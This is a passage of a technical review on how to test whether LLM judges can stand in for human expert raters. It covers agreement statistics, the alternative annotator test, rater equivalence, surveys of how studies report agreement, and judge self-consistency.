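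One system, CodeVisionary, did better than people on readability. It has several AI agents score an item separately and then negotiate a shared score. Running on the small model GPT-5.4-mini, it had an alpha of 0.52 with the pooled label, against 0.40 for a held-out student. When both predicted the median of the same eight students, its lead was 0.16 and statistically significant. But pairs of students had an average alpha of only 0.18, so that median came from a group whose members hardly agreed. On the fluency of code summaries, CodeVisionary did much worse than people, with an alpha of 0.02 for Java and 0.09 for Python.

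### Human-Ceiling Agreement

A developer who wants to rank many judges needs one number for each. He and colleagues propose Human-Ceiling Agreement, or HCA, which gives more weight to items that people agree about. It uses three average distances for each item:

- C is the distance between two people's scores.
- D is the distance between the judge's score and a person's.
- R is the distance between a random score and a person's, where the random scorer uses each score as often as people do across the whole dataset.

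The weight of an item is R − C, or zero if that is negative. HCA is then

HCA = Σ weight × (R − D) / Σ weight × (R − C)

A random scorer gets about 0. A judge gets 1 if it is as close to people on the weighted items as they are to one another.

He et al. give an example in which three people score three items from 1 to 5, and all five scores are equally common in the dataset. Only two of the items count, and the judge gives both a 4.

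| People's scores | C | R | Weight | Judge's score | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 4, 4, 3 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 4 | 0.33 |
| 1, 3, 5 | 2.67 | 1.73 | 0 | any | not needed |

The judge's HCA is (2.00 × 1.00 + 0.67 × 1.00) / (2.00 × 2.00 + 0.67 × 0.67), or 0.60, which means the judge closes 60% of the gap between random scoring and human agreement. The calculation leaves out the last item because people's ratings of it differed more than random scores would.

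If the judge had given the first item a 5, it would have chosen the median both times, and its HCA would have been 1.05. The median is closer to individual scores than those scores are to one another, so an HCA above 1 shows that a judge is good at finding the middle of a panel's opinion. It doesn't show that the judge is more accurate, because the formula doesn't include the right answer. If all three people had overrated the first item, a judge that scored it correctly would have had a lower HCA.

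A score below 1 doesn't prove that a judge is worse than a person either. HCA gives the most weight to items on which these particular people happened to agree, so it has the same selection problem as the results for unanimous items. In the earlier example with three people who are each right 85% of the time, only the unanimous answers would count. The equally accurate fourth person would match 85% of those answers and get an HCA of 0.70. With a panel of six, an extra person would get 0.78. These figures are for pass-or-fail labels and would differ on a longer scale. He and colleagues could find the right benchmark for each dataset by calculating HCA for a held-out person.

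On commit messages, GPT-4 had an HCA of 0.75 for "what" and 0.87 for "why", and Opus 4.8 had 0.79 and 0.76. Without a held-out person's HCA, it is unclear whether any of these scores is below a typical rater's. The scores can also depend on few items. For "what", the 34 unanimous messages account for 46% of the weight.

He and colleagues divide the average weight by the average distance between people to flag datasets that can't separate good judges from bad ones. The result is 2.30 for the content of Java summaries but 0.19 for their readability, where random scores are almost as close to the students' scores as the students' scores are to one another. CodeVisionary's HCA of 1.13 on readability is therefore weak evidence of how well it judges readability.

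### Two panels, two verdicts on the same judge

All of these methods take the panel as given. *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) makes it possible to test the choice of panel because two separate panels rated the same summaries. In one set, about a palace guard who slipped on a manhole cover, one summary includes the words "caught on camera camera camera". Three experts gave that summary an average of 1.7 out of 5 for fluency and gave a well-written summary of the same story 5.0. Five crowdworkers gave the two summaries averages of 2.8 and 3.4.

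The two panels' average ratings are almost unrelated, and an AI judge agreed fairly well with the experts but hardly at all with the crowdworkers. Narayanan also tested whether a larger judge would close the gap, using six sizes of the model Qwen2.5.

| Average over the four criteria | With the experts | With the crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest judge (0.5 billion parameters) | 0.13 | 0.03 |
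| Largest judge (32 billion parameters) | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| One member of the panel with the rest | 0.76 | 0.62 |

Making the judge 64 times larger greatly improved its agreement with the experts but not with the crowdworkers. The experts' average predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge did, so the low correlations with the crowdworkers were not due to a flaw in the judge.

Each crowdworker agreed fairly well with the other four, so their ratings were not random. To find out why they agreed, Narayanan measured how much of the variation in each panel's ratings depended on which of 16 systems had written the summary. The system accounted for 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' ratings but only about 1% in the crowdworkers', no more than expected by chance. The news article accounted for 11% to 16% of the variation in the crowdworkers' ratings, compared with about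 6% expected by chance. The crowdworkers seem to have responded to something that all 16 summaries of an article had in common, such as the article's subject.

A ceiling calculated from the crowdworkers' ratings doesn't show whether they responded to the summary's quality or to the article's subject, because five people can agree equally well on either. For coherence, both panels have a ceiling of about 0.9. Dividing the largest judge's correlation with each panel by that panel's ceiling gives 0.03 for the crowdworkers and 0.64 for the experts.

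A developer who had only the crowdworkers' ratings would conclude that the labels were good and the judge was useless. The opposite mistake, accepting a bad judge, could be more harmful. A judge that reproduced the crowdworkers' rating habits could agree with them almost as closely as they agreed with one another, and pass validation, but still fail to identify which system writes better summaries.

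Narayanan suggests checking whether a panel's ratings differ between systems at all before using them to validate a judge that will compare systems. The crowdworkers' ratings would fail this check. Passing it is not enough, because a panel could distinguish systems by something irrelevant, such as the length of their summaries. The result also doesn't prove that the experts were right about quality. Two panels can rarely be compared in this way. Of 13 published resources that Narayanan examined, only SummEval allowed it for individual items. DICES, a dataset about the safety of conversational AI, has separate ratings of the same items from several groups of people, but all its responses come from one model, so there are no systems to compare.

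Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, found a similar split between the panels with two other judges, except on fluency. They also calculated the held-out expert baseline for each criterion. The figures are ordinal alphas with the experts' median.

| Criterion | Held-out expert | Gemma 3 | Qwen 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
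| Consistency with the article | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Fluency | 0.57 | −0.38 | −0.19 |
| Relevance | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

The judges predict the experts' median rating better than a held-out expert does on relevance, and worse on everything else. Their lead on relevance is partly due to the held-out expert predicting the median of two people, which is noisier than the median of three that the judges predicted. Correcting for this with the formulas for noisy ratings would raise the expert's figure to about 0.45, still slightly below both judges.

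The negative alphas for fluency come mostly from how the judges used the scale. The experts' median score was 5 for 86% of the summaries, but the judges usually gave lower scores. The judges had instructions to penalise capitalisation errors, and SummEval's summaries are all in lower case. The judges' rankings still agreed somewhat with the experts', with rank correlations of 0.25 and 0.30. Removing the instruction about capital letters might therefore improve agreement more than switching to a better model.

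### When raters see one another's scores

The baseline also depends on how the panel worked. Alpha among SummEval's experts rose from 0.41 in the first round to 0.71 in the second, which is enough to change whether a judge appears to match an expert. Suppose a judge correlates at 0.55 with the average of three experts, and treat alpha as the correlation between two of them. With an alpha of 0.41, another expert should correlate with that average at 0.53, so the judge would look as good as an expert. With an alpha of 0.71, the expert's correlation should be 0.79, and the judge would look much worse. In practice, the judge's own correlation would probably change too, because the second round changed the labels.

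Other studies of AI-written summaries report similar increases. In *One Prompt To Rule Them All* (2024), which used summaries of product reviews, alpha among three raters rose from 0.50 to 0.80 between two rounds. The largest rise, from 0.34 to 0.76, was in ratings of how specific a summary was. In *LLMs as Architects and Critics for Multi-Source Opinion Summarization* (2025), alpha rose from 0.70 to 0.86, and the paper attributes the improvement on relevance to fuller guidelines. Better guidelines are a good reason for agreement to rise, because an AI judge can follow them too. But if agreement rises because raters defer to a colleague, the baseline becomes harder to reach and the labels are no more accurate.

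Even the published 0.71 is the wrong benchmark for most judges. Haldar and colleagues point out that it measures agreement between individual experts using interval distances, whereas their own analysis compares judges with the experts' median using ordinal distances. The figure also combines criteria on which the experts' reliability varied widely. For the final ratings, Narayanan estimates a single expert's reliability at 0.90 for consistency but only 0.45 for relevance.

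The right baseline depends on whom the judge will replace. If it replaces one expert who works alone, the first-round scores are the fairer comparison. If it replaces a panel that discusses its scores, the second-round agreement is closer to what the developer would lose. Publishing the ratings from both rounds lets developers make either comparison.

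## Tests of whether a judge can stand in for an expert

Even a matched comparison doesn't settle whether a judge can replace an expert, because both agreement rates contain sampling error. If a judge agrees with an expert on 35 of 50 answers, or 70%, the 95% confidence interval is 56% to 81%. If it agrees on 350 of 500, the interval narrows to 66% to 74%.

In small samples, it is easy to mistake a lack of evidence for a difference for evidence that the judge and the expert are equally good. Suppose a judge matches the pooled label on 35 of 50 answers and a held-out expert matches it on 40. Only the expert matches it on ten answers, and only the judge matches it on five. A standard test finds no significant difference (p = 0.30), but the confidence interval runs from the judge being 5 points better to the expert being 25 points better. With 500 answers and the same proportions, the interval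 would run from the expert being 5 points better to the expert being 15 points better.

To show that a judge can stand in for an expert, a researcher has to decide in advance how large a shortfall in accuracy is acceptable, then collect enough answers to rule out a larger one. Suppose the judge and the expert are equally accurate, and on 30% of answers only one of them matches the label. For an 80% chance of ruling out a shortfall of 20 percentage points, the researcher needs about 50 answers, compared with about 190 for 10 points and about 740 for 5 points.

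The matched gap and Human-Ceiling Agreement measure how far a judge is from people, but neither sets a limit on the acceptable distance. Other methods do, and the oldest comes from automated essay scoring.

### The rule from essay scoring

In April 2012, Mark Shermis of the University of Akron presented a paper claiming that software graded essays as well as expert raters (Perelman, 2024). The university reported "virtually identical levels of accuracy" in a press release. *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (Williamson, Xi and Breyer, 2012) set out how a testing organisation should check such software. Williamson, Xi and Breyer all worked at Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate school.

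Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, summarise the thresholds that became common practice:

- The correlation between software and human scores, or their kappa with quadratic weights, should be at least 0.70.
- This agreement should be less than 0.10 below the agreement between two human raters.
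- The average software score should be within 0.15 standard deviations of the average human score.

The threshold is 0.70 because its square is 0.49, which means the software accounts for about half of the variation in the scores. The limit on the average difference catches software that is too lenient or too strict.

Williamson and colleagues wrote these guidelines for software that complements human raters on high-stakes tests. ETS used its e-rater software this way on the GRE, according to *Evaluation of e-rater for the GRE Issue and Argument Prompts* (2012). The software's score served as a check on a human score, with a discrepancy threshold of half a point. An AI judge usually grades alone, so a developer who applies the guidelines' thresholds to it has no human score alongside the judge's.

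The thresholds also work differently when experts disagree more. The next table uses the formulas for noisy ratings to show how closely a judge's scores must correlate with error-free scores to meet each condition.

| Correlation between two experts | One expert's correlation with error-free scores | Needed for a shortfall of 0.10 | Needed to reach 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.63 | 0.47 | impossible |
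| 0.6 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| 0.8 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.74 |

When experts correlate with each other at 0.8, the two conditions are equally strict. When they correlate at 0.4, a judge much worse than an expert can stay within the limit on the shortfall, but even a perfect judge can't reach a correlation of 0.70. Experts correlate below 0.8 on many of the tasks for which developers use AI judges.

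*Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems* (Loukina, Madnani and colleagues, 2020) shows, with simulated scores for 10,000 responses, that a system's measured agreement with human raters depends on how reliable those raters are. The researchers compared one scoring system with pairs of raters whose correlation with each other ranged from 0.40 to 0.80. The system's scores stayed the same, but their correlation with the average of two raters rose from 0.69 with the least reliable raters to 0.86 with the most reliable. The margin by which this correlation exceeded the raters' correlation with each other shrank from 0.30 to 0.05. When the researchers tested different systems against different raters, some nearly perfect systems ranked below mediocre ones on this measure.

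They recommend a statistic that removes the raters' noise, the proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE):

PRMSE = 1 − (judge's mean squared error against a rater − variance of raters' errors) / variance of true scores

Suppose true scores have a variance of 0.7, experts' errors have a variance of 0.3, and the judge's squared error against an expert averages 0.5. The judge's PRMSE is 1 − (0.5 − 0.3) / 0.7, or 0.71. A single expert's PRMSE would be 1 − 0.3 / 0.7, or 0.57, so the judge predicts the true scores better than one expert does.

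Estimating the noise requires at least some answers with two independent ratings, and the correction assumes that experts' errors are random. PRMSE also has no accepted pass mark. Casabianca and colleagues mention a test question on which a scoring system had a PRMSE of only 0.25, although its weighted kappa was 0.86 and its average score nearly matched the human average.

### The alternative annotator test

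*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* gives a yes-or-no answer to whether a judge can replace human annotators. It needs at least three annotators, because with two it would only show which of them the judge resembles more. The procedure has five steps:

1. Set one annotator aside. For each item, measure how closely that person agrees with the remaining annotators, and how closely the judge does. For labels, this is the share of the remaining annotators who chose the same label. For scores, it is the typical distance from their scores.
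2. Calculate how often the judge is at least as close as the person, and how often the person is at least as close as the judge. Ties count for both.
3. Subtract a margin from the person's figure, because the judge is cheaper. Use a t-test to check whether the judge's figure is significantly higher than the result.
4. Repeat this for every annotator, and correct for the number of tests with the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure, which limits the expected share of false wins.
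5. Calculate the winning rate, the share of annotators the judge has beaten. The judge passes if the rate is at least 0.5.

Suppose three experts and a judge label 100 answers. Expert A is closer than the judge to the other two experts on 18 answers, the judge is closer on 10, and they tie on 72. Counting ties for both, the judge scores 82% and A scores 90%. The recommended margin for experts is 0.2, so the judge's score has to be significantly above 70%, and it is (p = 0.012). If the results for the other two experts are the same, all three wins survive the correction and the winning rate is 1. With a margin of 0.1, the judge would not beat any of the experts.

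The margin is therefore the most important choice in the test. The paper recommends 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators such as trained students, and 0.1 for crowdworkers, because experts cost more and are usually more reliable. Across the paper's datasets, nearly every model passed with margins above 0.3 and nearly every model failed with margins below 0.05.

When three experts each label every answer pass or fail, the difference between the two figures in step 2 equals the difference between how often the held-out expert matches the other two experts and how often the judge matches those same two. A margin of 0.2 is therefore 20 percentage points. Given enough answers, a judge that matches experts 56% of the time will pass if experts match one another 75% of the time, and a judge that picks labels by coin toss will pass if experts match one another only 65% of the time.

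The paper partly guards against this by recommending that researchers report the annotators' agreement and use a margin of 0.1 or less when agreement is low. But a margin of 0.1 would still let a judge that guesses at random pass if the experts agreed 58% of the time, as they did when comparing research reports in a study by Artiles and colleagues. A researcher who uses the test on such a task should check that a random judge would fail.

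The wide margin also explains why the test needs so few items. The paper recommends 50 to 100 items, and the t-test needs at least 30. With a margin of 0.1, most of the paper's datasets needed 100 to 150. In its simulations, a judge exactly as noisy as the annotators passed with fewer than 50 items at a margin of 0.2, but did not pass at margins below 0.1.

### Which judges passed

The paper tested six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets, although only four could handle the two datasets with images. With plain instructions, 25 of the 56 combinations of model and dataset passed. After the researchers tried other prompts, at least one model passed on every dataset except MT-Bench.

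The models did much worse on the three datasets the paper classes as labelled by experts. Only two of the 18 combinations passed with plain instructions, despite the wider margin. Both involved OpenAI models judging emotional support for queer teenagers. On SummEval's news summaries, no model passed until the prompt included four examples with the experts' scores. GPT-4o-mini then beat 77% of the experts on average, in repeated samples of 100 items.

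A judge that fails the test isn't necessarily worse than an expert, because the test assumes it is worse until there is enough evidence otherwise. GPT-4o did at least as well as the held-out person 77% of the time on both MT-Bench and the emotional support data. In the test, it beat three of the four experts on emotional support but none on MT-Bench. Sample size may explain much of this difference, since each annotator had labelled about 640 items in the emotional support data but only 82 in MT-Bench.

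Passing doesn't always show skill either. On SummEval, a small Mistral model did at least as well as the held-out expert more often than any other model, although its correlation with the experts was only 0.12. The majority score for consistency with the article was 5 for 89% of the summaries, and Mistral nearly always gave a 5. The paper acknowledges that a judge that gave every summary a 5 would pass on this criterion, because it would tie with the expert so often. To make such a judge's failures count, the paper suggests giving more weight to items with rare labels.

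A variant of the test suits studies with only one expert. The researcher recruits non-experts and checks whether the judge or a non-expert agrees more closely with the expert. Passing shows that the judge is a better substitute for the expert than those non-experts are, so the test is easier to pass when the non-experts are weak.

### Judge's Verdict

*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2025) compared 54 AI judges with people by a different standard, the spread of agreement between pairs of people. The researchers collected 1,994 answers to questions about documents. Three annotators with relevant expertise and each of the AI judges compared every answer with a reference answer and scored it 0, 0.5 or 1.

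A judge first had to correlate at 0.80 or more with the annotators' average score, and 36 of the 54 did. For those judges, Han and colleagues averaged the kappa with each annotator and calculated

z = (judge's average kappa − average kappa between annotators) / standard deviation of the annotators' kappas

A judge counted as "human-like" if its z-score was between −1 and 1, and "super-consistent" if its z-score was above 1. Twenty-three judges were human-like and four were super-consistent. The correlation filter did not change these counts, since all 18 judges it removed had z-scores below −2.

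With three annotators, the standard deviation comes from only three pairwise kappas. The test is also easier to pass when those kappas vary more. If they are 0.79, 0.80 and 0.81, a judge with 0.78 gets a z of −2.4 and fails. If they are 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90, a judge with 0.73 gets −0.9 and counts as human-like. Collecting more answers wouldn't solve this, because the spread reflects differences between people as well as sampling error.

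The published z-scores also don't fit the annotators' average kappa. That average was 0.801, but a judge with a kappa of 0.780 has a z-score of −0.04, which would put the average near 0.78. Han and colleagues state that the human average varies with the judge in the group, but in their formula it depends only on the annotators. The z-scores imply a standard deviation of about 0.025. With that standard deviation and an average of 0.801, none of the four judges classed as super-consistent would qualify. GPT-4.5 is classed as human-like with a kappa of 0.806, while a model with a lower kappa, 0.804, is classed as super-consistent.

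"Super-consistent" is a misleading name. Han and colleagues measured how well these judges agree with people, not whether they give the same score twice, and the highest kappa was 0.813, only 0.012 above the annotators' kappa with one another. If the annotators' errors were independent, a perfect judge would reach about 0.90. On these figures, the four judges are roughly as accurate as one annotator.

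Han and colleagues suggest that judges with higher agreement may identify correct answers more reliably than individual people, or may follow the majority view and miss subtleties on which people reasonably differ. Kappa can't distinguish these explanations, because it also rises when a judge copies the annotators' shared mistakes.

The ranking gives some reason to suspect that conformity matters. Llama 3 70B, a model from 2024, was super-consistent with a kappa of 0.811, while OpenAI's much newer GPT-5 chat model failed with 0.720. The older model is unlikely to understand the answers better, so the newer one may be applying a stricter or more lenient standard than the annotators. Experts could settle the question by reviewing the answers on which the judges and the annotators' majority disagree, without knowing who gave which score.

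### A judge's worth as a number of raters

Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, measure a judge's performance by the size of the smallest panel of human raters whose combined label scores at least as well as the judge's. They originally called this measure survey equivalence and now call it rater equivalence.

To calculate a judge's rater equivalence, researchers hold out one rater and measure how well the judge predicts that person's labels. They then combine the labels of panels of one, two, three or more of the other raters and measure how well each panel predicts the same person's labels. Plotting the panels' scores against their size gives a "power curve". The judge's rater equivalence is the panel size at which the curve reaches the judge's score. In one of the paper's examples it is 1.96, equivalent to using two raters on 96% of items and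 one on the rest.

Suppose experts match one another 75% of the time on pass-or-fail labels and make independent errors. If panels vote and break ties at random, they match another expert at the following rates.

| Experts in the panel | Match rate with another expert |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 75.0% |
| 3 or 4 | 81.3% |
| 5 or 6 | 83.6% |
| 7 | 84.6% |
| Unlimited | 85.4% |

A judge that matches an expert 80% of the time is equivalent to 2.8 experts. The match rate soon levels off as experts are added, so a small error in the match rate becomes a large error in the number of experts. If the 80% comes from 500 answers, its confidence interval is 76% to 83%, which corresponds to 2.2 to 4.9 experts.

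The way a panel combines its labels also affects the result. A second expert adds nothing here because the panel settles ties at random, and a weak combining method makes the judge look better. Resnick and colleagues propose a method that learns from the whole dataset how likely the next rater is to give each label. They prove that no other method gives a better panel when judges and panels state probabilities and are scored by cross-entropy, a standard measure.

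Most AI judge studies have too few experts to use the measure fully. With three experts per item, one has to supply the label, so the panel can have at most two. A judge that beats that panel is worth at least two experts, but the data can't show how many more.

Resnick and colleagues score judges against one rater at a time because majority labels can distort the result. Suppose that for each answer in a set, 60% of people would pass it and 40% would fail it. A judge that always passes agrees with 60% of people, but it matches the majority label of a very large panel nearly 100% of the time. This argument applies when opinions legitimately differ, or when mistakes on obvious cases matter more than mistakes on borderline ones.

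If there is a right answer and every mistake is equally harmful, no panel size guarantees that judges will be ranked correctly. Resnick and colleagues prove that a panel of three raters can rank two judges in the wrong order even when a single rater would rank them correctly. In such cases, they recommend checking the judge against the truth, such as a biopsy result, for at least some items.

### When the tests disagree

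The same judge can pass one of these tests and fail another. The next table compares three judges on a task where pass and fail labels are equally common. Experts agree with one another 75% of the time on average, a kappa of 0.50, and the three pairs of experts have kappas of 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55. The sample is large enough that sampling error is negligible.

| Judge's match rate with an expert (kappa) | 60% (0.20) | 72% (0.44) | 80% (0.60) |
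|---|---|---|---|
| Essay rule: less than 0.10 below the experts | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Essay rule: at least 0.70 | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Alternative annotator test, margin of 0.2 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Judge's Verdict: correlation of 0.80 | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Judge's Verdict: z-score | Fail | Fail | Super-consistent |
| Rater equivalence | Below 1 | Below 1 | 2.8 |

The judge that matches an expert 80% of the time is more accurate than any one of these experts, but it fails both tests that have a fixed threshold. A good grader can reach those thresholds only when the experts are reliable enough. The judge at 60% is only ten points better than a coin flip, but it passes the alternative annotator test because the test allows a fixed loss of agreement in exchange for a cheap judge. The judge at 72% fails on its z-score only because these experts happen to be similar. It could have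 counted as human-like if one expert had been more unusual.

In a small sample, the results would diverge in other ways. The alternative annotator test tends to fail a good judge, because it assumes the judge is inadequate unless the data show otherwise. The essay rule and Judge's Verdict make no allowance for sampling error, so they can pass or fail a judge by chance. Resnick and colleagues show that rater equivalence tends to come out too high in small samples, which favours the judge.

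For a developer who wants to replace one expert, the held-out comparison in the alternative annotator test is a fair baseline. The developer should base the margin on how much harm extra mistakes would do, and state it as a difference in match rates. For a judge of medical advice, a margin of 5 points may be more appropriate than 20, but would require several hundred answers rather than 50.

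## Surveys of how studies report agreement

Most tests of whether an AI judge can replace an expert require a figure for agreement among the experts, or the ratings needed to calculate it. Four reviews from 2026 examined how researchers validate AI judges, but none counted how many studies published that figure.

### Judges in healthcare

For *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) searched titles and abstracts in five databases for phrases such as "LLM-as-a-judge". They screened 541 records from January 2023 to February 2026 and included 134 studies, 46 of them from the last two months of that period. They summarised how closely AI judges agreed with experts, as measured by three widely used statistics.

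| Statistic | Studies | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match rate | 13 | 0.66 to 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Cohen's kappa | 10 | 0.59 to 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Pearson or Spearman correlation | 13 | 0.40 to 0.94 | 0.69 |

At least one study appears in two rows, so the table covers at most 35 of the 134 studies.

The researchers recorded 18 details of each study, including the judge model, the statistics, the sample size and whether anyone had compared the judge with experts. They didn't record how many experts took part, how the study pooled their labels or how well the experts agreed. Their results therefore can't show how many of these judges did as well as an expert.

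The medians have no common baseline. A match rate of 0.83 is very good if the rate among experts is 0.75 and poor if it is 0.95. The number of labels also differs between tasks. The lowest match rate, 0.66, comes from a task with four labels. If those labels were equally common, kappa would be 0.55, higher than the 0.46 for a match rate of 0.73 on two equally common labels. Li, Li and colleagues do not combine the results into a single estimate because the studies differ so much, but they conclude that judges often show moderate to strong alignment with experts.

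The ranges also depend on which result represents each study. The highest correlation, 0.94, is for one of five dimensions on a scale of psychosocial safety. Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 when it checked medical concepts, but 0.24 when the researchers had altered the concepts. The published range leaves out the lower figure. In a study by Chen, Wen and Zulkernine, a judge matched at least one expert 83% of the time but the majority of experts 51%.

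Matching "at least one expert" is an easy standard, because any pass-or-fail label meets it when the experts disagree. If three experts all agree on 62.5% of answers, a judge that picks labels by coin toss would match at least one of them on 69% of answers, but the majority on only 50%.

Li, Li and colleagues warn that kappa can be much lower than the match rate, citing a study by Yao and colleagues in which DeepSeek-V3 had a match rate of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59. They attribute such gaps to one label dominating, but these two figures imply chance agreement of only about 51%. With two labels, the split would be roughly 58 to 42, so neither label dominated. An exactly even split would give a kappa of 0.60 at the same match rate. Their explanation could still be right if the task had three or more labels.

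With two equally common labels, a match rate of 0.83 would mean a kappa of 0.66. The gap between the two medians, 0.83 and 0.78, is much smaller, but it doesn't measure the effect of correcting for chance because the medians come from different sets of studies.

*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) is a smaller review with more information about the experts, including a count of the human evaluators in 49 studies.

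| Human evaluators | Studies |
|---|---|
| None | 13 |
| 1 to 4 | 21 |
| 5 to 19 | 10 |
| 20 or more | 5 |

Among the 36 studies that used evaluators, the median number of evaluators was three and the lower quartile was two. At least a quarter therefore had too few people to hold one out and pool the others' labels. Six studies didn't state their evaluators' credentials. In the others, the "experts" ranged from graduate students to specialists with decades of experience.

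A large panel doesn't guarantee many ratings per item. Li, Akhtar and colleagues place HealthBench in the top group because 262 physicians worked on it, but most of the cases OpenAI used to check its grader had labels from only two physicians each.

The same review reports agreement of 0.82 to 0.93 on structured documentation tasks and 0.47 to 0.71 on complex reasoning. The 0.47 appears to be MedHELM's intraclass correlation, and the 0.71 appears to be HealthBench's highest macro F1 for a model. Random guessing scores about 0 on intraclass correlation and about 0.5 on macro F1, so the range has no clear meaning. The review also treats agreement among physicians as a ceiling on these tasks, although a judge can exceed it.

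### Papers on text generation

Outside medicine, many researchers use AI judges without comparing them with human ratings. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract information from 14,171 papers at four language-technology conferences, and analysed 3,334 that dealt with text generation. Of the 2025 papers on text generation, 46% used AI judges and 43% used human evaluation. About a third of the papers that used a judge, or 16% of the total, compared it with human ratings.

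From 2020 to 2025, 679 of the papers used AI judges. Of these, 433 also collected human ratings, but only 254 compared the two. In about three quarters of the remaining 179, people and AI judges assessed at least one of the same qualities, so the researchers could probably have made the comparison with little extra work.

In papers that compared AI judges with people, median correlations were moderately high for overall quality but near or below 0.4 for fluency and coherence. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues conclude that judges struggle with specific qualities. But the same pattern would appear if people agreed less with each other about those qualities, and the researchers don't report how well people agreed. Their checklist for future papers includes a comparison between judge and people, but not agreement among the people.

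The survey's quality check shows how easily an unfair comparison can arise. Two annotators agreed with each other 75.6% of the time on whether a paper had compared its judge with people, and the extraction model agreed with their merged answers 88.9% of the time. These figures don't show that the model is more accurate than an annotator, because only the model was compared with merged answers.

*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of 33 papers on judges used in languages other than English, is stricter about the need for validation in each language. But it counts a judge as compared with human or reference labels if the researchers made the comparison in at least one language. A judge checked only in English could therefore count, even if the researchers also used it to grade answers in Yoruba.

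*Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) cites a 2021 survey by Celikyilmaz and colleagues, who found that only 18% of 135 papers on text generation included an analysis of agreement. This is the closest figure to a count of how many studies lack a baseline, but it predates the widespread use of AI judges.

### Baselines that don't match

Some studies report how well the raters agree with one another but compare it with the wrong figure. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), an AI judge's scores correlated at 0.30 on average with the mean of three volunteers' scores. The paper describes this as similar to the volunteers' agreement with one another, which it calls the "practical ceiling". But if two volunteers' scores correlate at 0.30, another volunteer's scores should correlate at 0.41 with the mean of three, and a perfect judge's at 0.75. The AI judge was probably worse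 than a volunteer and had plenty of room to improve.

*Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) handles a similar result better. Three annotators scored each of 198 answers, and the judge's scores correlated with their average at 0.56 for technicality and 0.42 for helpfulness. Both correlations were higher than those between annotators, and the paper explains that averaging probably smoothed out individual noise. It also discloses that four of the five annotators were authors of the study, and that the fifth agreed with them at least as closely as they agreed with one another.

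### Whether a judge gives the same rating twice

Studies also often don't report whether the judge would give the same rating if run again. Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three open-weight judges three times each, with the same prompts and settings. The judges marked SummaC's news summaries as consistent or inconsistent with the article, scored SummEval's summaries from 1 to 5, and chose between pairs of MT-Bench conversations or called a tie.

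The next table gives Krippendorff's alpha in all rows except the last, which gives an estimate of the highest agreement with a person that each judge could reach, given its inconsistency.

| | Llama 3.1 70B | DeepSeek-R1, distilled version | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC: judge with itself | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| MT-Bench: judge with itself | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| MT-Bench: judge with people | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
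| MT-Bench: highest possible with people | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.52 |

Qwen, the most consistent judge, gave the same MT-Bench verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of comparisons. Two of its runs therefore agreed, on average, on at most 74% of comparisons. Newer judges may be more consistent, at least on simpler tasks such as judging the yes-or-no criteria in *JHealthBench-L*.

Inconsistency in a judge lowers its agreement with experts in the same way as noise in the experts' ratings. Spearman's formula includes both:

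highest agreement = √(judge's self-agreement × agreement between two people)

On MT-Bench, two people had an alpha of 0.478, so Qwen could have reached at most √(0.563 × 0.478), or 0.52, even if its average verdict perfectly reflected people's views. This calculation treats alpha as a correlation and assumes that errors are random.

Running the judge several times can therefore help. By the Spearman-Brown formula, averaging three runs would raise Qwen's expected agreement with a person from 0.43 to about 0.51, slightly above the agreement between two people. On SummaC, taking the majority verdict of three runs raised the average accuracy across the two labels from 79.4% to 80.6% for Qwen, from 69.8% to 72.3% for DeepSeek and from 59.1% to 61.4% for Llama.

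A developer can also make a judge give the same answer each time by switching off sampling, the random element in how a model chooses its words. This didn't make the judges more accurate, and Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that it harmed the judges, but the losses of 0.2 to 0.7 points were no larger than the usual variation between runs. A judge can also be consistently wrong, as LLaMA-3-8B was in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*.

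Small changes to the prompt can reveal instability that repeating the same prompt would miss. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) add typos, line breaks and synonyms to a judge's instructions, and compare the judge with people only if its scores remain stable. This check helps explain a poor result, but a judge that fails it may still have a valid agreement figure, because the figure already reflects some of the judge's inconsistency.

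Less is known about whether people repeat their own ratings. Haldar and Hockenmaier found no data on this in existing benchmarks, although it would help explain why experts disagree. For example, two experts might agree on 75% of answers. If each also matches their own earlier labels only 75% of the time, random slips could account for all of their disagreement. If each always repeats their earlier labels, they are applying different standards.

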